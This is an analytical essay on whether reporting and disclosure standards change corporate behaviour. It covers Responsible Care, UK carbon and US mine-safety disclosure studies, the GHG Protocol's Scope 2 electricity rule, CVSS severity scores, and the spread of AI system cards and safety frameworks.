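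Project Zero's list from early November gives some idea of how hard the new deadlines will be to meet. It contained 57 flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had dealt with, 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. Some vendors would presumably have worked faster with a shorter deadline, but these figures leave out the slowest cases, which were still open.

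## Whether reporting changes what companies do

Project Zero's results had no comparison group, and most reporting standards have the same problem. A company can follow a format faithfully while its emissions rise every year, so the number of companies using a standard, which its supporters tend to cite, doesn't show whether reporting changes conduct. To find that out, researchers have to estimate what the same companies would have done without reporting.

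The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how much evidence of a programme's standing can differ from evidence of its effect. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) describes research that questioned the programme's effect on pollution. The industry replied partly that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised the programme as a leading initiative, which was evidence of its standing but did not address pollution.

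### Who joins a voluntary scheme

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust, and the chemical industry was one of them.

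The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution to cut. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could meet by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. One of its board members called this arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside check and had never expelled anyone for falling short.

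King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms in the programme grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory. Both members and non-members had to report to it, so the study tests what the programme added to an existing legal duty. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry.

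The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more for their size and sector. A simple comparison could make the programme look more effective than it was, because heavy polluters often have cheap improvements left to make. After controlling for size, visibility and initial emissions, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

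A second test compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms that the data do not capture. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but the test relied only on firms that joined or left after 1990, which gave it little data. King and Lenox are fairly confident that members did not improve faster, and much less sure that the programme held them back. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, or done better on accidents and other matters that the study did not measure.

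Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry. The industry's rate of improvement rose after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the long-term clean-up came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production. The study did not compare the chemical industry with any other, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

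### Moving public figures into financial reports

Studies of two legal duties found clearer effects, although neither duty made companies disclose much new information. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries between 2009 and 2018.

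Downar and colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group's emissions changed. If UK companies' emissions fell from 100 to 90 while their European peers' fell from 100 to 98, the estimated effect of the UK reporting duty would be a cut of about 8%, which is what they found.

The emissions figures came from the EU trading scheme's register. Outside verifiers had checked them in the same way before and after 2013, so companies could not have produced the fall by changing how they counted emissions. Anyone could already look up a plant in the register, but to find a company's total, they had to work out which plants it owned.

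Other events could have produced the same result, and Downar and colleagues tried to exclude several of them:

- The UK introduced an extra carbon charge on power stations in 2013, so they left out the energy sector.
- They also left out plants that had closed, even temporarily. Including these would have made the effect larger.
- Emissions might have fallen because companies produced less. But emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales. This check is imperfect, since sales depend on prices as well as on output.
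- The UK companies might have been an unusual group. Pairing each one with a European company in the same industry and with similar emissions gave a cut of about 10%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues put it at 14–18%, depending on the specification. Some companies may have shut their own generators and bought electricity instead, which moves emissions into Scope 2, a category the study did not cover. The same law also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed.

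More importantly, the effect did not last. The UK companies cut their emissions at once and kept them lower for about two years, but then the two groups converged. The UK duty may only have brought forward cuts that European companies made a little later. An EU reporting duty that applied from 2017 could have helped the European companies catch up, but the gap had begun to close before then. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the 8% cut in arguing for the disclosure of AI risks but does not mention the convergence, which makes the cut a weaker precedent.

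The American study is about mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mostly about financial regulation, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety violations and mining deaths in their financial reports. They also had to file a notice promptly when they received certain serious safety orders (SEC, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, 2011). The mine safety regulator was already publishing these records on its website.

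Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines belonging to registered owners with mines whose owners were not registered. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* puts the number of registered owners at 151. Their mines had about 11% fewer safety citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries than the other mines. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the owners made real safety improvements and gave up some productivity to do so.

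An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010, three months before the Act became law. Regulators responded by raising the average proposed penalty for a violation, according to The New Republic's *Upper Big Branch Officials Are Facing Criminal Charges*. Because the higher penalties applied to both groups of mines, the comparison should remove most of their effect, unless regulators were especially hard on large listed companies. Counting citations per hour of inspection also keeps a change in the number of inspections from looking like a change in safety.

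A second difficulty is that listed and private mines differ. Gilje and Wittry found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that coal-mine safety deteriorated sharply under listed companies' ownership, mostly where productivity rose most. Listed owners may therefore have had more room to improve, and the same reporting duty might improve safety less at private mines. Mine operators also report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be under-reporting. Under-reporting is less likely to explain the fall in citations, because inspectors write those.

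Investors reacted to the reports. When a citation appeared in a company's filing as well as on the regulator's website, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website. After an imminent-danger order, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed a notice about it. Managers therefore had a financial reason to avoid further citations.

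### Whether a reported cut is a real one

King and Lenox had to rely on figures that the plants themselves reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. Those figures can fall because a plant pollutes less per tonne of output, produces less, or reports differently.

Reporting thresholds alone can create an apparent improvement. Many plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,920. Its releases have fallen by 2%, but the solvent disappears from its report, so the inventory appears to show a cut of 4,000 pounds. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses data from Massachusetts to estimate how much such thresholds affect the conclusions people draw.

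Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, telephoned plants to ask how much of each reported reduction came from changes in operations and how much from changes in production. Plant staff know more about this than anyone else, but they also supplied the original figures.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked the air emissions that plants reported against readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution monitors. Plants had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. A fall in reported emissions is therefore weak evidence of cleaner air. The mismatch does not prove that any particular plant lied, since a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources and may be upwind of the plant. The study had no group of plants that were exempt from reporting, so it cannot show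 whether the duty to report reduced pollution.

Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, and the alarming figures in the inventory turned out to be false. The UK study is more reliable in this respect because its data had passed an outside check.

### Coverage, penalties and readers

The four cases differ in several ways at once, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of any one feature.

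| Case | Who has to report | Penalties | Where the information goes | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Members of the trade association | Expulsion in theory, never used | The association | Mostly other members |
| UK emissions | Listed UK companies | Fines for directors who neglect the duty to report | Annual reports | Investors, customers and staff |
| US mine safety | Mine owners registered with the SEC | Existing fines for safety violations | Financial reports | Investors |
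| Toxics Release Inventory | Plants above set thresholds | Fines for failing to report | A public database | Neighbours, campaigners and regulators |

Mandatory reporting matters because it reaches companies that would rather say nothing. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* that mandatory reporting on environmental, social and governance matters improved disclosure most among firms with poor records. Harmful incidents also became less likely. But Woody objects that the mine rule leaves out every company not registered with the SEC, so it cannot make mining as a whole safe.

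The studies disagree more about penalties. King and Lenox conclude that an industry scheme probably needs explicit sanctions from well-informed outsiders. They cite the nuclear industry's scheme as one that worked. Its association twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King also says, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

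The UK and mine-safety reporting duties added no penalty for bad results, yet conduct improved, at least for a while. Christensen and colleagues and Downar and colleagues attribute this to pressure from investors and others. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues instead that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive environmental change and disclosure works best through legal mechanisms. Both positions could be partly right. Carbon prices and safety fines already applied to the companies in both studies and to their comparison groups, so they do not explain the extra improvement. But managers might have cared less about the publicity if the law had not already made emissions and violations expensive.

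The evidence that it matters where information appears is stronger, because the UK and mine-safety studies both concern information that was already public. Moving it into a document investors read seems to have been enough to change how companies behaved. This fits the history of the Global Reporting Initiative, whose reports few outsiders read.

None of the four studies compares voluntary and compulsory versions of the same report. The UK case comes closest, since more than two thirds of the companies there had already given emissions data to CDP voluntarily. Downar and colleagues cite a study by Grewal, which found that UK companies already reporting to CDP cut emissions more after 2013 than CDP reporters elsewhere. The law therefore seems to have had some effect beyond that of voluntary disclosure, though Grewal relied on the companies' self-reported figures.

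### Whether voluntary schemes prepare companies for law

Supporters of voluntary schemes can reply that studies comparing members with non-members miss the benefit of preparing for a later law, because the law eventually applies to both groups. A scheme may develop methods and train staff, which makes such a law cheaper to follow and easier to pass. The UK's 2013 rules did not prescribe a method for counting emissions but recommended using a widely recognised independent standard, and by then the Greenhouse Gas Protocol was available.

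Schemes can also improve. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox had studied the earlier version, which had no outside checks. King says a federal government report credited their research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

This reply is hard to test and could excuse almost any scheme that shows no results of its own. A scheme may also prevent a law instead of preparing for it, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Researchers would need to compare whether industries that had a voluntary scheme before a law complied sooner or improved more than industries that did not. Responsible Care cannot provide that evidence for toxic emissions, because the law already required companies to report them before the scheme began.

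## How a weak electricity measure became hard to replace

The chemical industry took about thirteen years to replace Responsible Care's codes, although only its members had to follow them. A measure that thousands of companies, their investors and several governments rely on is harder to change, even when its faults are well known. For example, critics objected to the rule for counting emissions from purchased electricity before the Greenhouse Gas Protocol formally adopted it in 2015. The Protocol's staff have been revising it since 2022 and do not expect to publish the replacement until the end of 2028.

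### How a choice becomes locked in

The economist Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, people can end up with the worse of two technologies even though everyone chooses sensibly. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. After 100 adoptions, A would be worth 20 and B 34. But the first user picks A, which makes A slightly better for the next user, and nobody has a reason to start on B.

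Chance can also decide the outcome. Suppose half of all companies prefer reporting format A by 5 points, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each existing user adds 1 point to a format's value. Companies choose one at a time, in random order, and at first each takes its favourite. If a run of A's supporters happens to put A more than five users ahead, B's supporters start choosing A too, and after that the lead can only grow. Arthur proved that in a market like this one format eventually wins, and that you may not be able to predict which from their merits.

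Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within about ten days.

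Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that August Dvorak, who held the patent, had probably been involved in them. A government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues more generally that a choice that looks poor only in hindsight is not a failure, because nobody could have done better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis considered lock-in a real problem only if people knew of a better option and could have switched at a reasonable cost, and they argued that proven cases of this are rare. The maker of a better keyboard, for example, could profit by paying to retrain typists.

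That last argument is weaker for reporting standards, because nobody owns a better way of counting emissions, so nobody can recover the cost of converting users to it. But their test is worth applying to the electricity rule. It requires evidence both that the existing measure is bad and that a better one was available.

### Two figures for the same electricity

Power from many generators mixes on the grid, so a company can't tell which of them produced the electricity it uses. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the 2015 guidance on Scope 2, the Protocol's category for purchased energy, therefore requires two emissions figures. The *location-based method* uses the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. The *market-based method* uses the contracts and certificates the company has bought.

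A renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable generation. The generator can sell it separately from the electricity, and the buyer can count one MWh of its own consumption as emissions-free. Under the 2015 guidance, buyers generally match certificates to consumption over a whole year, so a company can buy certificates from a solar farm to cover the power it uses at night.

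Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and buys certificates for 80,000 MWh. Only 50,000 MWh of its consumption falls in hours when the certified generators are producing enough to cover it.

| Method | Calculation | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100,000 × 0.4 | 40,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched by the year | (100,000 − 80,000) × 0.4 | 8,000 tonnes |
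| Market-based, matched by the hour | (100,000 − 50,000) × 0.4 | 20,000 tonnes |

The company used the same electricity in all three rows. The table applies the grid's average emission rate to power without a matching certificate. This favors the company, because the average includes renewable power that other companies have already claimed. If the unclaimed remainder, known as the residual mix, emitted 0.5 tonnes per MWh, the hourly figure would be 25,000 tonnes.

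The case for keeping both figures in 2015 was that they inform different decisions. A company that insulates its buildings or moves to a cleaner grid lowers its location-based figure. Signing a contract with a new wind farm may not change that figure, because one company's purchase barely moves the average for a whole grid, so the company would get no credit without a market-based figure. Keeping both was also a compromise between established practices. Many American and European companies already bought certificates and wanted to count them, but the British government had decided in 2008 that companies should normally use the grid average unless their supplier could prove that a green tariff brought additional carbon savings. The University of Edinburgh Business School, which hosts a collection of research critical of the market-based method, reproduces that decision and lists an open letter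 rejecting the use of contracts to calculate Scope 2 emissions.

The guidance let companies choose which figure to use for tracking their targets. A company that had paid for certificates had a reason to choose the lower figure.

### What certificates did to reported emissions

A market-based figure can fall without any power station changing what it does. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) distinguish three reasons for this, which people often confuse:

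- *Additionality*: the generator would have produced the power anyway, so the purchase changed nothing.
- *Deliverability*: the power could not have reached the buyer, perhaps because it was on a different grid.
- *Double counting*: two companies count the same renewable power, one through a certificate and the other through a grid average that still includes it.

A rule that fixes one of these problems can leave the others unfixed. Hourly matching, for instance, prevents companies from claiming solar power at night but does not show that their purchases led anyone to build a solar farm.

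In 2022, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues studied 115 companies with science-based targets, which are emissions targets meant to fit the Paris Agreement. They recalculated the companies' reported Scope 2 emissions for 2015 to 2019 without the reductions claimed through certificates. The combined cut shrank from 31%, which was in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, to 10%, which was not. Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits* reports the study's projection that 42% of the Scope 2 cuts these companies had pledged would not reduce pollution in the atmosphere.

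These results depend on the assumption that certificates pay for no new renewable power. Earlier research supports this as a rough approximation, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), but it is unlikely to hold for every purchase. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credits the Protocol's framework with helping to fund facilities that have generated more than 260 gigawatts of renewable energy, but a wind farm that sells certificates might have been profitable without them.

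A later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), made a less sweeping assumption, that only some certificates would become invalid under three proposed restrictions. The generator would have to be close enough to the buyer, the facility would have to be new enough, and the buyer would need a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract to buy a project's output, usually for many years. The study adjusted the reported emissions of 206 companies accordingly. With all three restrictions, the companies' combined emissions cut between the base year, typically 2019, and 2022 fell from 21% to 17%, and the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%.

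The first change is much smaller than in the 2022 study, partly because the restrictions leave some certificates valid. The restrictions can also raise a company's base-year emissions. Suppose certificates halved a company's otherwise constant emissions in both 2019 and 2022, but only the 2022 certificates met the new rules. The company would have reported no cut, but its recalculated cut would be 50%. Bjørn and colleagues found a few companies that would look better under stricter rules because they had moved to better certificates. The rise in the number of companies missing their targets probably means that many were only just on track. The study did not test hourly matching, so it does not show how the Protocol's proposed revision would have affected these companies.

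### The attempted repair

GHG Protocol began a formal revision of the Scope 2 guidance in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the proposals, and the Protocol's standards board approved them for public consultation in July 2025. The proposals kept both methods but made two main changes to the market-based one. Large companies would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and the certified power would have to be plausibly deliverable to where they used it.

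The drafters had already made several concessions. Most organisations would be exempt from hourly matching and could keep matching annually. Companies without hourly data could estimate their consumption from standard profiles, and a "legacy clause" would protect existing contracts.

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026, including an extension. It drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, and non-profits and academics made up 13%. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) shows how 909 respondents rated compulsory hourly matching. The table omits the smaller groups and neutral respondents.

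| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Consultants | 81 | 33% | 59% |
| Non-profits | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All respondents | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Even without the companies and industry groups, support would have been only about 36%, so they didn't simply outvote everyone else. People with money at stake are also more likely to answer a consultation, so it isn't a representative poll. They include the software providers that would sell the tools for hourly matching.

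Some opponents thought the proposal did not go far enough. Matthew Brander, a co-author of both certificate studies, said in Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026) that some people "just want the status quo", which lets companies claim power they could not physically have used. But he has also argued in a paper that the proposed market-based rules would still produce false claims. WattTime, a non-profit that works on electricity emissions, complained to the Protocol that its proposal lacked a test of additionality. People could therefore give the proposal a low rating because they thought it was too strict or because they thought it was not strict enough.

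On 14 July 2026 the board discussed how to proceed. According to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the staff described two theories in the responses. One was that companies should buy new clean power produced at the time and place they use it, because only such purchases finance the plants the grid needs. The other was that simple annual rules attract more buyers and so more money. The staff suggested a separate metric for each theory, with different claims attached. In an informal poll, more than two thirds of members supported developing the idea, but the board made no formal decision on it at that meeting. At the end of the month, GHG Protocol announced that its experts would work on several market-based approaches.

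Nobody has yet decided whether companies would have to report both metrics, one or neither. If both were optional, a company could publish whichever looked better, like the salesman in Milgrom's model. The Protocol also plans to separate the physical inventory from market-based figures and from estimates of what a company's actions achieved. This should at least stop companies from subtracting one type of figure from another.

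GHG Protocol (2025) expected to publish the new Scope 2 standard in 2027. The merger with ISO's standard has since delayed publication to late 2028.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had considered requiring hourly matching. Minutes from one of its expert groups record "strong opposition" and a proposal to recognise companies that do it voluntarily instead. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported on 24 November that SBTi's new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation by the hour. A company could still claim the lower annual figure, but readers could see how much of it depended on matching over a year rather than by the hour.

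Stauffer (2026) reports in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* that Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates that record when the power was generated. The next electricity measure may therefore develop from one large company's practice, much as BP's inventory did.

### Whether stricter rules would reduce clean-power buying

Opponents' best argument is that a more accurate rule could lead to less clean power. ACORE (2026), an American renewable energy association, warned that compulsory hourly matching could lead companies to sign fewer long-term power purchase agreements. It wanted the Protocol to say that companies "may" match by the hour, rather than "shall". Among respondents who opposed the requirement, 87% feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, and 86% objected to the cost of collecting and auditing the data. Some pointed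 out that utilities and registries in parts of Africa and Asia cannot yet supply hourly data.

A hypothetical example shows when this argument would be right. Suppose companies buy certificates for 1 million MWh a year under annual matching, and 10% of that power comes from plants that would not otherwise have been built. The purchases then add 100,000 MWh of clean power a year. A stricter rule that raised the share to 50% would add less clean power only if purchases fell by more than 80%. If the rule raised the share only to 20%, a fall of more than 50% would be enough.

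The argument depends on how many buyers would leave and how much more the remaining purchases would achieve. Supporters cite computer models of electricity grids, including work from Princeton University, in which hourly matching reduces emissions more than annual matching does. In *The escalating battle over renewable energy certificates (RECs)* (Roberts 2025), two participants in the revision argue for local, hourly matching as a way to stop companies from competing to buy the cheapest certificates. Critics reply that such research often assumes companies buy from new plants, which the Protocol's proposal did not require. A company might have met the hourly rule with certificates from an old hydroelectric dam that would have run anyway. In that case, the share of purchases that added new power might barely have risen, and even a modest loss of buyers would matter.

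There is some evidence that buying has already declined. In Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, the energy specialist John Powers says that fewer companies have signed PPAs in 2026, both because data centres have pushed up prices and because companies want to know the accounting rules before they commit. The second reason suggests that a long revision can discourage buyers, whatever rule it produces.

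Even if the opponents are right about clean-power buying, 8,000 tonnes is not a better estimate of the emissions from the example company's electricity than 20,000. They defend the market-based figure mainly as an incentive, while many readers take it for a measurement. Some respondents argued that it accurately records what a company bought. That is reasonable, but then a company should not describe the figure as the emissions from the power it used.

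### What kept the measure in place

Contracts are the most visible obstacle to hourly matching, but they explain only part of the resistance. Companies signed long agreements expecting to count the power under the existing rules, and the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) asked the Protocol not to undermine established ways of buying renewable electricity. The proposal's legacy clause would have protected existing contracts. Although the clause had broad support, most respondents still opposed hourly matching.

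Targets probably matter more. The example company's reported emissions would rise from 8,000 to 20,000 tonnes without any change in its operations, and it would have to explain the increase to investors. It might also have to spend more to meet a target it had already said it had met. The 2025 certificate study suggests that this could happen to many companies. *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* (Worland, 2026) describes executives becoming guarded or going quiet when asked about carbon accounting.

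Laws make the Protocol as a whole harder to replace, but they are less of an obstacle to removing the market-based figure. European and Californian reporting rules draw on the Protocol, as the Kleinman Center notes, and once regulators cite a text, the people revising it have to consider the regulators' timetables as well as their own. IFRS S2, however, requires the location-based figure and not the market-based one. It also cites the 2004 edition of the Protocol, so a new edition would not automatically change what companies report under it.

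The people who use the measure also have a large say in revising it. When the Kleinman Center's report came out in April 2026, five of the board's eleven members came from business or finance, four from universities or research bodies, and none from environmental groups. A new standard needs a two-thirds majority, so any four members can block it, and either the business members or the researchers could do so on their own. If neither group accepts the other's proposal, the 2015 guidance stays in force.

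Danny Cullenward, who wrote the report, was a member of the board at the time, though he has since resigned. He had also filed a formal complaint about its procedures, so he was not a neutral observer. He objected that the board voted in secret and published no minutes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what influenced its decisions, but he did not accuse other members of voting for their employers' interests. GHG Protocol later released some minutes. The board backed the hourly proposal for consultation at its July 2025 meeting and approved its summary of that meeting a year later.

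This lock-in differs from the kind in Arthur's model, where users stay because a technology works better when others use it too, and they might all gladly switch together. Most companies already calculate the location-based figure, so they could make it their headline number with almost no new data or software. Many prefer the market-based figure because it is lower, and would still prefer it if every other company switched.

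The case passes part of Liebowitz and Margolis's test. The main objection to the market-based figure was known before 2015, and a usable alternative, the grid average, existed. Whether the grid average was better depends on the purpose. It gives a more credible estimate of the emissions from a company's consumption, but a company that finances a wind farm gets almost no credit for it. It is also unclear whether hourly matching would have been a large improvement, because many independent researchers rated it poorly. The evidence that the existing measure is weak is stronger than the evidence for any one replacement.

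A rival measure could still appear. Linklaters (2025) reported that a coalition called Carbon Measures was designing a ledger-based system to track the emissions of individual products. The coalition would have to persuade companies, target-setting bodies and regulators to change together, which is the problem Arthur described.

### A severity score used as a measure of risk

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, became hard to replace for a different reason. People used it to answer a question it was not designed for. CVSS grew out of work for a US government advisory council and first appeared in 2005. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since.

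Most people see the CVSS base score, which combines how easily an attacker could use a flaw with how much damage could follow. It leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and how important the affected system is to its owner. Suppose a flaw in a little-used printer program scores 9.8 and attackers ignore it, while a flaw in a company's payment system scores 6.5 and criminals use it every day. A company that first fixes everything above 7 will start with the printer program. CVSS also has metrics for threats and local circumstances, but organisations have to fill in some of these themselves, and many use only the base score.

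FIRST's user guide for the 2019 version states that CVSS measures severity, not risk. By then other organisations had built rules on the score. Under the payment-card industry's security standard, a company generally fails its external scan if the scan finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical under CVSS on their internet-facing systems, and 30 days to fix those rated high.

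Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci had already tested the CVSS score as a guide to risk in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). They compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar unexploited flaws. Choosing which flaws to fix by high score alone was about as effective as choosing at random. Evidence that criminals were buying and selling an exploit for a flaw was a much better guide.

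FIRST also publishes an alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two scores on about 139,000 flaws in data from October 2023. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 flaws, of which attackers used about 28.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Attacked flaws fixed | Attacked flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
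| CVSS score of 7 or more | 574 | 23 | 5 |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 27 | 17 | 10 |

The EPSS rule requires about a twentieth of the work but misses twice as many attacked flaws. An organisation with plenty of staff might reasonably choose the CVSS rule, though few have the staff to fix more than half of all flaws quickly. The figures come from before AI made it much easier to find and attack flaws, so predictions based on earlier attacks may now miss more attacked flaws.

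The base score is appealing partly because it rarely changes, so an auditor can easily check whether a company fixed every flaw scored above 7 within 30 days. An EPSS estimate can change daily. Scanning tools and contracts also refer to CVSS, so a company that adopts a better method internally may still have to report the old score to its customers.

FIRST tried to reduce the misuse in version 4.0, published in November 2023, by adding labels that show which metrics a score includes. A base score alone is now "CVSS-B", and one that also includes threats and local circumstances is "CVSS-BTE". CISA had taken a more direct approach in 2021, when it began listing flaws that attackers were known to be using and set deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. But it also kept the 2019 directive, with its severity-based deadlines, in force.

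## How frontier AI safety reports spread from 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks and system cards both spread quickly from one company to its rivals, but each company kept control of its own text. A frontier developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, without outside approval. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's list. By contrast, critics objected to GHG Protocol's electricity rule for years before GHG Protocol agreed to revise it.

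### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed in 2019. They wanted developers to publish a short document with each model, giving its intended uses, the data used to test it and how well it worked for different groups of people. A face recognition model might do well overall but badly on dark-skinned women, which an average score would hide. A page or two was enough to cover a model built for a single task.

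OpenAI published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card was much longer than a typical model card and covered dangers that the 2019 format had no heading for, such as the model helping someone plan an attack. Some of GPT-4's outside testers belonged to a team that later became METR, the non-profit that proposed safety frameworks.

Anthropic and Google published similar reports under different names. Anthropic called its reports "model cards" until early 2025, when it switched to "system cards". Google was still using "model card" for Gemini 3 late that year. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the cards of five frontier developers and found that each emphasised something different. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including work by several outside organisations. Anthropic's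 card for Claude 4.5 described the model's behaviour as an agent in the most detail and also covered the model's welfare. Meta's card for Llama 4 covered the model's environmental footprint, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 focused on which requests the model refuses.

The same study found 947 different section names in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, and licence terms appeared under eight. Most of the cards came from outside the frontier companies, so the figures probably overstate the inconsistency among those companies. Still, they show how inconsistent a widely cited format became when no convenor maintained it.

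### From one policy to twelve

In a post explaining the latest rewrite of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) described two aims it had when it published the first such framework. It wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also wanted to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would write similar policies that might become voluntary standards or inform laws. Outsiders usually have to guess whether a company discloses information to shape laws, but Anthropic stated this aim itself. It did so after several such laws had passed, though, so hindsight may have made the plan look neater than it was.

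Anthropic called each set of safeguards in its first policy an AI Safety Level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, because it could not yet tell what models at those levels would be like.

OpenAI said on 26 October 2023 that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It did so in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI published the first version that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

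Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, governments got sixteen companies to pledge to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The deadline seems to have led more companies to publish. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its March 2025 edition covered twelve.

Then the growth stopped, and METR still counted twelve that December. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework:

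- 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, all from China
- Mistral AI, from France
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from Abu Dhabi

IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So twelve of the twenty signatories had clearly done what they promised. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none either.

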